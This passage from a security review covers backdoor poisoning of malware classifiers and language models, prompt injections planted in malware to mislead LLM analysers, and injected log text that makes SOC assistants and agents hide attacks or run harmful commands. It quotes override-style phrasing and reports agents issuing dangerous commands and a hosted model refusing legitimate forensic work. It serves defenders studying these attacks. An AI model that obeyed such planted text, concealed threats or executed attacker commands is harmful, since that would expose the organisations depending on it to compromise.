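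The tests covered three filters. Isolation Forest looks for files that are easy to separate from the rest, HDBSCAN looks for dense clusters, and spectral signatures look for a shared direction in the data. The table gives the results for LightGBM with the 17 editable features. Without a filter, 44% of marked malware passed under the CountAbsSHAP attack and 17% under the combined attack.

| Filter | CountAbsSHAP: planted files removed | CountAbsSHAP: malware that still passed | Combined: planted files removed | Combined: malware that still passed | Harmless files removed |
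|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 100% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 9,000–11,000 |
| HDBSCAN | 56% | 29% | 27% | 16% | 93,000–115,000 |
| Spectral signatures | 16% | 33% | 5% | 21% | 45,000 |

Isolation Forest removed all the files planted by the CountAbsSHAP attack, along with under 4% of the harmless training files. But the researchers had restricted it to the 32 most important features, assuming the attacker would target those. When it used all the features, it found only about 1% of the planted files. None of the filters helped LightGBM much against the combined attack, although spectral signatures reduced the share of malware that got past EmberNN from 15% to 3%.

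In these tests, an attacker had to choose between a strong pattern and a well-hidden one. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, found ways to get both. They attacked LightGBM on EMBER's 2018 data and on 64-bit Windows programs from its 2024 edition, planting 1% of the training files. They added the pattern to harmless files that already resembled malware, because such files lie near the model's decision boundary and have more influence there. In the next table, the malware percentages were measured before any filtering, and the filter is Isolation Forest.

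| How the attacker chose the values | 2018: malware that passed | 2018: planted files the filter found | 2024: malware that passed | 2024: planted files the filter found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest (MinPopulation) | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Combined | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |
| Low influence, often found together | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

The attack's success depended heavily on which files the attacker marked. When the attacker marked random harmless files in the 2024 data, no method got more than 18% of malware past the classifier. A vendor could therefore watch harmless submissions near the decision boundary most closely, though its classifier also needs those files to learn to tell unusual software from malware.

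Utomo and colleagues changed only the lists of feature values and did not build working programs. They ran each test three times, and some results varied widely. For example, the 79% in the table has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Even so, a vendor should not assume that a strong backdoor will be easy to filter out.

### A backdoor for one malware family

Yang and colleagues reasoned that malware authors want to protect their own programs and have no reason to help anyone else's. Their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, looks for a pattern that works only in combination with characteristics that one malware family already shares. The attacker searches for the pattern m that minimises

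λ₁L(T) + λ₂L(R) + λ₃L(B) + λ₄‖m‖₁

T is the attacker's malware, R is all other malware and B is harmless software, each with the pattern added. Each L is a penalty that rises when the model flags the attacker's malware, passes other malware or flags harmless software. The last term keeps the pattern small, and the λ weights set how much each goal counts.

The researchers tested the attack on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, using two thirds of them to train a neural network. They planted about 100 apps, or 0.1% of the training set. For ten malware families, between 74% and 98% of the attacker's previously detected samples evaded detection. The pattern also let through between 9% and 66% of other malware, depending on which family it was designed for. In a test on three families, the attack still succeeded at least 88% of the time when the vendor already had about two thirds of the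 family's samples, correctly labelled as malicious.

A narrow backdoor is harder to find because most malware carrying the pattern still triggers an alert. The detector MNTD could usually distinguish models with Severi's backdoor from clean ones, but Yang and colleagues report that it did not detect Jigsaw Puzzle. In their main tests they altered feature lists, but they report that the attack also worked when they inserted real code into apps. They split the apps at random instead of by date, so the results do not show how long the backdoor would keep working as malware changed and the vendor retrained.

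### Repairing the model after training

A vendor that cannot find the planted files may still be able to remove what the model learned from them. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses a small set of clean files to identify neurons that a backdoor has probably altered. It then trains the model further on the clean files, but reverses the direction of the updates to those neurons. The paper reports that this reduced attack success from 100% to almost 0%, including against Jigsaw Puzzle, with clean data equal to 1% of the training set.

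This is promising for neural networks, but a decision-tree model such as LightGBM has no neurons to repair. The clean files may also be hard to get. For EMBER, 1% is 6,000 files, and the vendor must be confident that no attacker has touched any of them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, found that leading repair methods worked much less well when the clean data had a different distribution from the training data. Their study was not about malware, but it suggests that a vendor cannot simply use a few thousand files from well-known software companies. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), which Severi also worked on, reports a defence that lowers attack success with few false positives, without a separate clean dataset or any assumption about the type of model.

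Monotonic classifiers should resist patterns that only add features, regardless of the training data. But an attacker could submit harmless programs containing features the malware needs, so that the model learns to give those features less weight. Severi and colleagues did not test monotonic classifiers.

### Whether the number of planted files or their share matters

A large training set protects a vendor fairly well against attacks that must poison a fixed share of it, but not against attacks that need only a fixed number of files. For a vendor with 100 million training files, even the 0.1% poisoned in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiments would be 100,000 files.

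For language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiments on this question up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully backdoored model would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

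One hundred planted documents did not work, but 250 did for every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. Planted examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and success depended mainly on the number of those examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

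The result does not show that 250 files would backdoor a malware classifier. Souly and colleagues did not test any security classifiers, and their attacker had an advantage that malware authors lack, because each planted document contained both the trigger and the response the model was meant to learn. A malware author plants harmless files that contain the trigger, but the model must then label malicious files with that trigger as harmless, a combination absent from its training data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors from initial training would survive the later training that turns a language model into a product.

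The malware experiments cannot show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of planted files or on their share of the training set. Severi and colleagues varied the number of planted files but kept EMBER at the same size, so the number and the share changed together. A vendor could separate the two by planting the same number of files in training sets of different sizes and measuring how much marked malware gets past the classifier. Until someone does this, a vendor should not rely on the size of its training set for protection, especially since Spelter and colleagues needed so few records to put backdoors in network detectors.

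### Controls on training files and their costs

MITRE ATLAS recommends access controls and limits on publishing datasets to mitigate poisoning. These measures make stored data harder to tamper with, but they do not stop an attacker from submitting files to a platform open to everyone. Signing the finished model does not help either, because the vendor would be signing a model that had already learned from the planted files.

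A vendor can limit how many training files it takes from each source. With a cap of 100 files per account, an attacker needs 60 accounts to plant the 6,000 files used against EMBER, but only one to plant the 100 apps used in Jigsaw Puzzle. A cap of five raises these numbers to 1,200 and 20. Attackers can open more accounts, as they can with caps on spam reports. A strict cap also discards files from honest contributors who submit a lot of unusual software. Counting near-identical files as one would have greatly reduced the influence of the VirusTotal variants. It would do less against Severi's attack, which can hide the same pattern in thousands of unrelated programs.

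Provenance records show where each file came from, when it arrived and who supplied its label. If a vendor discovers that a source was malicious, it can remove all of that source's files and retrain the classifier. The vendor has to store these records for every file and pay for the retraining. It can also record only what the platform supplying the files reveals. VirusTotal (2025) describes how the security company Acronis filtered submissions by country while investigating attacks on users in Colombia. Country data helps with such searches, but it is too broad to identify one attacker's uploads.

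For harmless files, the vendor could go further and accept only programs that come directly from their publishers or carry a valid digital signature. Modifying a signed program normally invalidates its signature, so an attacker could not mark other companies' signed software without detection and would have to write and sign their own. But many custom programs are unsigned, and their variety is one of the main reasons vendors use shared platforms.

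Independent labelling means that the vendor checks files itself instead of counting other engines' verdicts. This keeps it from copying their mistakes, and running the VirusTotal variants would have revealed that most did not work. Independent labelling takes a lot of computing time at scale. Severi and colleagues ran each program for up to two minutes. At two minutes each, 10 million files would take one machine 38 years, or 1,000 machines about two weeks. Independent labelling also does nothing against planted files that really are harmless. Against backdoors, it is mainly useful for building the trusted set that repair methods need.

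Waiting before training on new files gives antivirus engines time to recognise malware that they missed at first, and analysts time to notice a flood of similar submissions. But the classifier becomes less accurate in the meantime. In the tests by Incer and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's detection rate fell by roughly 1.4 percentage points a month. A vendor could reduce this loss by training on confirmed malware immediately and holding back only files labelled harmless, since the backdoor attacks described here rely on those. The classifier would then be slower to learn about new legitimate software and would probably raise more false alarms on it. A patient attacker can outlast any fixed delay by submitting harmless files early and releasing the malware only after the vendor has trained on those files.

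## Malware that carries text aimed at the language model examining it

To get past a trained classifier, a malware author has to work out which features of a file affect its score. If a language model examines the file, the author can simply add a sentence addressed to the model. This is indirect prompt injection carried by the malware itself. Fetterman (2026) calls it AI-analysis evasion in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, where Fetterman works, has traced the technique through malware collected since January 2025.

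### How text in a file reaches the model

Malware authors have long compressed, encrypted or scrambled their code to hinder the tools that examine it. Text aimed at a language model takes effect later, after software has extracted it from the file and passed it to the model for a verdict or an explanation.

The text that the software can extract depends on the kind of file. A script is already text, so the model may receive all of it, including comments that the computer ignores. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security explains that compilation removes comments but leaves log messages visible. A malware author who wants to reach the model through a compiled program must therefore put the text in a string inside the program. Some analysts connect the model to a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable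 instructions, and let the model request parts of the program. Cisco Talos' *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick* demonstrates this with IDA Pro and Ghidra.

The software builds a prompt from the designer's instructions and the text extracted from the file, and the model may mistake a sentence in the file for an instruction. A designer can put markers around the file's contents and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. That may help, but *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, warns that today's models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted content.

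The model's reply is also text, and the software has to convert it into a verdict. Suppose the software blocks a file if the reply contains the word "malicious" and passes it otherwise. A refusal doesn't contain that word, so the file passes. An attacker can therefore get malware past this design by stopping the model from answering, without having to convince it that the file is harmless.

### Text that asks for a clean verdict

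The earliest case Fetterman identifies is FRUITSHELL, a short PowerShell script that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker and accept commands. Two comment lines at the top, addressed to language models, claim that the file needs no analysis and only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code for generating primes. Google's threat intelligence group reported FRUITSHELL in real use, while Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a script for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission.

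Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos also traced one piece of evasion text to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks, and then found it in unrelated malware. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

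In June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal. The program contains a string with instructions for the language model examining it to forget its earlier ones, act as a calculator and report that it has found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) tested the program on OpenAI's o3, connected to a disassembler, and then on GPT-4.1. Both models ignored the instructions and continued the analysis.

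Check Point questioned how serious the attempt was. The program set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, so it looked like a prototype or a single component. The injected text was also clumsy, and Check Point expected a successful attack to need much better wording. Check Point's test is good evidence that this text failed against those two models, but much weaker evidence about other wordings or the models companies use now.

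A more direct request appeared in 2026 in malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. According to ESET, the security company StepSecurity found a prompt telling any model that analysed the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

### Text that stops the analysis

Other text in the same PyPI campaign seemed designed to make the model refuse. The security company Socket found fake system instructions and content likely to violate a model provider's policies, placed ahead of the malicious JavaScript. According to an analysis posted by Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, this header does not affect the software that runs the code, but it could affect a scanner that passes the beginning of each file to a language model without isolating it as untrusted data. The model might refuse, become confused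 or classify the file before reaching the malware.

ESET reported a simpler version in August 2026 and named it GuardBreaker. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used a malicious script early in an attack on a target in Ukraine to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware. One comment in the script asked for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group wanted to trigger a model's guardrail, the filter or refusal rule that screens its inputs and outputs, so that the model would stop before it reached the malicious code (Markovic, 2026, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*).

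GuardBreaker uses a safety guardrail against the defender. Training a model to ignore instructions in files may not help, because the guardrail can react to the subject of the text even if the model ignores the instructions. A separate filter might block the file before the model receives it. A stricter guardrail would probably make this attack easier.

An attacker can also try to make a working analysis session appear to have failed. macOS.Gaslight, Mac malware from mid-2026, is associated with this tactic. The malware's text might imitate an error message or a notice that the session has ended. The software that runs the model can check whether its request succeeded and whether the connection is still open, so it should never rely on the model's own statement that a session has failed.

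The last method fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. ESET describes a package on npm, the main public repository for JavaScript software, whose main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. At roughly five tokens each, 40,000 repetitions would fill a window of 200,000 tokens. A pipeline that cuts off whatever doesn't fit would discard the malicious script and send the model only the padding.

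The table groups the cases by what the attacker appears to have wanted.

| Aim | Cases | What the attacker wants to happen |
|---|---|---|
| False clean verdict | FRUITSHELL, Skynet, one PyPI prompt | The model reports that the file is harmless |
| Refusal | GuardBreaker, other text in the PyPI packages | A guardrail stops the analysis |
| Apparent session failure | macOS.Gaslight | The pipeline abandons the analysis as a technical fault |
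| Exhausted context window | The npm package | The model never receives the malicious code |

A false clean verdict requires the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The other three aims depend on how the surrounding software handles a missing or incomplete answer, so a company can defend against them without changing the model.

### Evidence of intent and evidence of effect

A comment addressed to a language model is strong evidence that its author expected, or at least hoped, that one would examine the file. In the GuardBreaker case, another recent attack by the same group supports this, because it checked whether the victim's machine was running IDA or Wireshark, two common analysis tools. But the comment is not evidence that any scanner in Ukraine refused to analyse the script, or that the malware got further because of it.

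Hosted models sometimes refuse legitimate security work. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that the main cloud model used by the AI company Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data during a breach in July 2026. That refusal did not require planted text. A blogger at danq.me (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude to summarise an article about the technique and being told that the model's safeguards had flagged the message. This was one informal test on an article, not a test of a malware scanner. These incidents make GuardBreaker plausible, though a scanner's result would depend on its model, its guardrails and what it does after a refusal.

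The email security company xorlab says that a project called Whisper fooled specific AI-based analysis systems, but outsiders can't check this without test results or the names of the systems. The company also says that nobody has found a single injection that works against all models.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products and benefit if customers take new threats seriously. These companies also collect the malware, so independent researchers would struggle to replace them. Their commercial interest matters most for claims about how common or dangerous the technique is. It gives less reason to doubt Check Point's report that the injection failed in its test, since a successful injection would have been more newsworthy.

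### What Talos measured

Fetterman's October 2026 study covers four malware families, FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE, and 84 samples that Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026, or between four and five a month. Talos deliberately searches for text aimed at language models, so the total depends on its search methods as well as on how often attackers use the technique.

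The techniques varied in sophistication, from simple comments to "template spraying", which is designed to trick specific language models (Cadieux, 2026, *Making sure the checks get printed*, a Talos newsletter). The name suggests that the attacker imitates the formats that different models use to separate instructions from other text. MANTLEMAZE carries text aimed at a model and also uses a more conventional technique, abusing vulnerable drivers to disable endpoint security software.

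The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of Talos's test runs. Cadieux's newsletter overstates the result by applying this figure to all the techniques, when the others did worse. The figure is still far more useful than a collection of suspicious comments, because it measures whether the text affects the outcome.

A company can't assume that its own scanner would fail 35% of the time, though. The rate depends on the models, the prompts and what counts as a favourable outcome. For instance, a refusal helps the attacker only if the pipeline then lets the file through. Fetterman's summary omits these details and the number of runs. If the figure came from 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 15% to 59%. With 1,000 runs, the range would narrow to 32% to 38%.

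A technique that works 35% of the time could still be valuable to an attacker with many targets. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

Repetition might help the defender as well. If a company runs the model three times on each file and acts on any malicious verdict, the attack must succeed all three times, which happens in 0.35³, or about 4%, of cases. But this also assumes that the runs are independent. If the text always works on one model and never on another, running the same model three times doesn't help. The extra runs would also produce more false positives.

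### What to do when the model gives no verdict

A pipeline needs a rule for every way an analysis can end, including refusals and timeouts. If the designer plans only for "malicious" and "clean" results, the software may treat refusals and timeouts as clean by default. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), ESET advises companies to find out exactly what happens when their tool refuses or can't finish a task. ESET also recommends that no single language model decide whether code is safe, and that a missing result trigger further checks.

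The next table applies this advice to five outcomes.

| Outcome | What the pipeline knows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The model found something suspicious | Quarantine the file and handle it like any other alert |
| Clean | The model received the whole file and reported no threat | Pass the file only if other checks agree |
| Refused | The model or its guardrail declined to judge the file | Hold the file and use a check that has no such guardrail |
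| Truncated | The model judged only part of the file | Hold the file and examine the rest |
| Timed out | The analysis did not finish | Hold the file, retry once, then use another check |

Truncation is the easiest of these to overlook because the model may still return a confident "clean" verdict for the part it received. The pipeline should compare the amount of text it extracted with the amount it sent, and mark the result incomplete if they differ. Splitting a large file into sections lets the model examine the rest, though malicious code may look harmless if the split separates its parts.

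An invented example shows why the last three outcomes need another check. A company sends 10,000 files a day to a language model, and 100 of them are malicious.

| Outcome | Malicious files | Harmless files | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| Clean | 5 | 9,702 | 0.05% |
| Refused | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Truncated | 3 | 59 | 5% |
| Timed out | 2 | 20 | 9% |

If the pipeline passes every file that lacks a complete verdict, it lets through ten more malicious files, raising the number missed from 5 to 15. If it blocks them all, it wrongly blocks another 99 harmless files, doubling its false positives. Neither default makes sense when only 109 files, about 1% of the total, need a second check. A check that detects 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless files would catch eight of the ten malicious files and block about two harmless ones.

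Attackers will also respond to whichever rule the company chooses. Suppose they learn that refused files pass, and they add text that triggers a refusal 35% of the time to all 100 malicious files. About 35 of the files would then get through because of refusals alone, or about seven with the second check in place. If the company instead blocked every refused file, an attacker could get a popular open-source package blocked by putting forbidden text in a comment in its code, which would be an availability attack like the poisoning of SpamBayes.

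The second check should use a different method from the first, because another language model with the same guardrail would probably refuse the same file. Schneier's post lists methods that the PyPI header doesn't defeat, including YARA rules (patterns that match known features of malware), string extraction and rules based on what a program does when it runs. For a script, the pipeline could also remove the comments and send the remaining code back to the model. It should keep a copy of the comments, which may be useful evidence.

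An attacker could try to overload the further checks. If each check takes two minutes in a sandbox, 109 files a day need under four hours of machine time, but an attacker who submits 10,000 files that trigger refusals would add about 333 hours. A limit on checks per sender would have the same weakness as a cap on spam reports per account. The system should hold files until their checks finish, because ESET warns that attackers could steer a system towards steps that need human review and take advantage of the delay.

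### Using the injected text to detect malware

Text written to mislead a model can also help defenders detect the malware. Cadieux advises security teams to treat commands to analysis systems as suspicious when they appear in a program. Ordinary software has little reason to contain them. The strings added in the CylancePROTECT attack, by contrast, came from a real game and looked normal on their own. FRUITSHELL's comment appeared unchanged in nine other scripts, so a rule matching it would have found all ten files.

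Fetterman goes further and argues that the text must always be plaintext and is therefore always detectable. The text the model receives must be plaintext, but the file on disk may not contain it in that form. Skynet, for example, stores most of its strings encrypted and can decrypt them when it runs. If a pipeline gives the model text recovered from a running program, or lets it use decoding tools, an injection could be encrypted in the original file, and a scan of that file would miss it. The company should therefore scan everything it sends to the model, immediately before sending it.

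Even readable text can escape detection. An attacker can reword a comment to avoid a rule that looks for an exact phrase. Using a language model to look for suspicious meaning instead gives the attacker another model to fool. Check Point Research's *PuzzleMask* (2026) describes how to embed a forbidden request in plain English prose so that a model with limited resources classifies it as harmless but the main model finds and extracts it. Check Point presents this as a way around quick policy checks on prompts, so it may work differently in malware, but it suggests that plaintext is not easy to screen.

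A rule that looked only for commands addressed to AI systems would miss GuardBreaker's comment, which asks for help with a weapon, and the npm package, which repeats a harmless phrase. In some phishing emails, the font size is a better clue than the words. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI* describes messages that hide an Adidas newsletter or an entire romance novel in tiny type, apparently to make AI filters rate them as harmless.

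Talos's collection can't show whether detection always works, because its search tool looks for known kinds of embedded text, and malware with text the tool doesn't recognise may be missing from the study. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a defender can inspect every word sent to the model and that the copied comments found so far are easy to match.

Harmless files can trigger these rules too. A security article may quote FRUITSHELL's comment, as Fetterman's does, and a legitimate application may contain instructions for its own language model. A rule is more useful on files that already look suspicious, because a larger share of its alerts will be real. If a rule matches 1% of malicious files and 0.05% of harmless ones, 83% of its alerts will be real in a queue where 20% of files are malicious. Among all incoming files, if one in 10,000 is malicious, only 0.2% of its alerts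 will be real. Such a rule would also miss 99% of malware, so files that don't match it still need the usual checks.

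## Language-model assistants that read logs written by attackers

Attackers can reach a language model more easily through logs than through malware. Text embedded in malware can affect a model only if someone gives it the file, but a company's servers record text from strangers all day, and the software behind a SOC assistant routinely passes those records to the model.

### How an outsider's words get into a log

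When a login fails, the server records the attempted username. A web server records each address that visitors request, along with the User-Agent, a line of text that identifies the browser. If a visitor's input crashes an application, the error message often includes that input. The sender chooses all of this text, so even someone without an account can put a sentence addressed to a language model in any of these fields.

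A company can't just delete attackers' text from its logs, because the text is evidence. In an attempted SQL injection, for example, the suspicious part of the request is what the attacker wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers should record the object names and request parameters that clients supply, but that accurate records pass attackers' text to every program that uses the log. Decoy systems increase this exposure because they invite attackers to leave text that a defender will later examine.

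A SOC usually keeps its logs in a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of events from across the company. When an analyst asks the assistant about an alert, software retrieves the matching entries and adds them to the prompt. An attacker can therefore use a single web request to send both an exploit and text meant to hide it from the assistant.

Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how text planted in a User-Agent field could manipulate Google's assistant for cloud customers. When a user asked about recent activity, the assistant's answer could include a phishing link, and the user could see the planted text only by opening an extra panel. About eleven weeks after Tenable reported the problem, Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. This fix removed one harmful result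 of an injection, but the model could still follow instructions in planted text.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes log text that made SOC assistants alter the details of an attack, hide it or invent events as a distraction. LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* later named Microsoft as the vendor in a case involving summaries of Windows event logs. Microsoft decided the issue didn't require immediate servicing.

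Some planted text never reaches the model because logging software may shorten or reformat the field that contains it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, John Seymour tested which fields carry injected text through a working SIEM to the agents that use it. A company could run the same test on its own pipeline by sending harmless marked text through each field and checking what arrives in the prompt.

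### False authority and forged structure

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text changes an assistant's output. They tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. They asked it to classify a log, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial logs, 120 of them malicious, and they added text to one field of every malicious log.

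The injected text took four forms: a direct command to ignore earlier instructions; a claim of authority, such as posing as a SOC administrator who had approved the activity; a fake end-of-log marker followed by a verdict that the activity was benign; and a command that looked like encoded data.

They also compared four versions of the assistant. The first had no defences and put log fields straight into the prompt. The second wrapped each field in labelled tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted. The third added a keyword filter that replaced likely injections before the model received them. The fourth used the tags without the filter and restricted the output to fixed answers. Testing each version with four kinds of text on three tasks gave 48 conditions.

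The table gives the share of malicious logs for which the attack succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the assistant labelled the log benign, omitted or played down the attack in its summary, or advised taking no action.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and keyword filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
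| Classification | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommendation | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average of all conditions | | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

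Direct commands never changed a classification, and text that looked encoded never worked on any task. The second result also serves as a rough control, because the model handled malicious logs correctly when they contained that text. Its failures elsewhere therefore probably came from what the attacker had written.

Forged structure works because the model must infer from the text where a log ends and an analyst's conclusions begin. An attacker who puts the end marker in a log entry can follow it with a conclusion that looks like the analyst's. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes the same method in email, where a message contains a fake email record with a false sender. The method worked on assistants built on ChatGPT and Claude.

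With no defence, forged structure corrupted 96% of summaries, but none carried an explicit benign label. Most of the corrupted summaries omitted the attack or described it mildly, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them.

### Why fixed answers did not always help

Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers stops it from repeating an attacker's links or commands. It doesn't change how the model interprets the log, so an attacker can still get it to answer "benign", which is one of the permitted answers. When the planted text claimed authority, the restriction raised the attack's success rate in classification from 15% (18 logs) to 33% (about 40 logs), a difference too large to be due to chance.

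Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with only a few possible answers gives more weight to the false claim. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the permitted labels included "suspicious", which should have let the model express doubt. The comparison with the keyword filter is easier to explain, because the filter removes some false claims before the model receives them, while a restriction on the output takes effect after the model has processed them.

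In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia, Nakajima (2026) reports much better results when the model must answer in an exact data format. His agent investigated a compromised Windows machine where the attacker had planted instructions in a scheduled task. When an analyst asked for a brief or casual review, the planted text hid the threat in up to 100% of trials, depending on the model. When the prompt required the exact format, the rate was 0% for three models and 12% for the fourth.

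Besides setting a fixed format, that prompt set out the steps of the investigation and made the model list its reasons and any signs of compromise. Pandey and Bhujang's fixed answers required no such list. Having to list evidence may have helped more than the format did, but only a test that varied the two separately could show this.

The averages in Pandey and Bhujang's study also make the defences look better than they would against a competent attacker, because they include text that never worked. An attacker who used the most effective text for each task would succeed 68% of the time with no defence, 43% with tags, 26% with the keyword filter and 30% with fixed answers. By this measure, the filter is slightly better than fixed answers. But the researchers didn't write their text to evade the filter, and an attacker who did could avoid its keywords.

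The study also reports no error rate on the 80 harmless logs in each test, so readers can't tell whether a defence reduced missed attacks by raising more false alarms. Its logs were synthetic, and the attacker couldn't adjust the text after seeing the model's answers. The rates probably don't apply to other systems. In a public competition against general-purpose agents, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), only 3.4% of 111,270 attempts to impersonate a trusted person succeeded.

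### Agents that can run commands

Pandey and Bhujang's assistant could only write text, but *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could also act on what they found in cloud logs. The benchmark's 42 items include error messages, build output and incident reports, and 32 of them contain an injected command while the other 10 are harmless. Shah stored the items as real resources on Amazon's cloud service, and the test software intercepted every command before it could run.

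Eight models received each item five times under each of three prompts. The first prompt let the agent investigate and fix problems, the second told it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the third told it to apply any fix directly. Each model went through 160 attack trials per prompt.

The next table covers the first two prompts. "Exact command" means that the agent's first dangerous command matched the attacker's word for word.

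| Model | Exact command, fixes allowed | Any dangerous command, fixes allowed | Any dangerous command on harmless logs, fixes allowed | Exact command, told not to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
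| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless logs help separate the effect of an attack from a model's general readiness to act. Llama issued dangerous commands on 44% of them, including some that described completed fixes, so it is unsafe even when nobody attacks it. Claude Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on malicious ones, though some of those on malicious logs were the attacker's. Claude Sonnet never copied the attacker's command, but the planted text seems to have influenced it, because it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and none on harmless logs.

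The most effective injected text looked like ordinary operations work. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials but issued the attacker's command in all five when an error message cited an invented company procedure. Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm. Claude Opus identified the injection in 128 of 160 trials but issued 25 dangerous commands across all 160. Gemini removed a suspicious address from one command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

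Six of the 32 attacks tried to run code of the attacker's choice on the company's systems. Six models issued a command to run such code at least once when allowed to make fixes, and neither Claude model ever did. Telling agents to apply fixes directly raised the number of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 22 to 28 in 30 trials, but lowered Llama's total from 29 to 19.

Telling the agent not to make fixes worked well for every model except Llama. But the agent still had the tools to make changes, so this protection depended on the model following the instruction. If the company removes those tools and denies the agent's account write permission, a misled model can't make the changes.

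Commercial guardrails missed nearly all of the 32 attacks. Azure Prompt Shield detected one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. ProtectAI's open-source classifier detected one and wrongly flagged a harmless item. Amazon's guardrail didn't inspect the results of tool calls, so it couldn't detect any. Shah reports that all the guardrails detected the same text when he removed the surrounding log format, which suggests that their developers had trained or tuned them on cruder attacks.

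Shah lists several limits. He wrote the attacks by hand and judged their difficulty himself. He used simple text patterns to identify dangerous commands and had not validated them. The agents could run any command, whereas many products restrict which commands an agent can run, and he tested no commercial debugging agent. The five trials of each item are also unlikely to be fully independent, so the results are less certain than they would be with 160 independent trials.

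### Newer models and newer attacks

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o were already old when Shah ran his tests in April 2026. Google, Anthropic and Moonshot AI have since released successors to the models he used as well, so his ranking doesn't cover the models now available. His finding that models differ greatly is more likely to hold than the individual rates he measured.

A newer demonstration suggests that a low rate on a fixed benchmark gives limited reassurance. Researchers at Tenet, an Israeli security startup, presented an attack called Ghostjacking in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, an agent reads the log of a request and acts on the attacker's text in it, even though a firewall blocked the request itself. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the method worked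 on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

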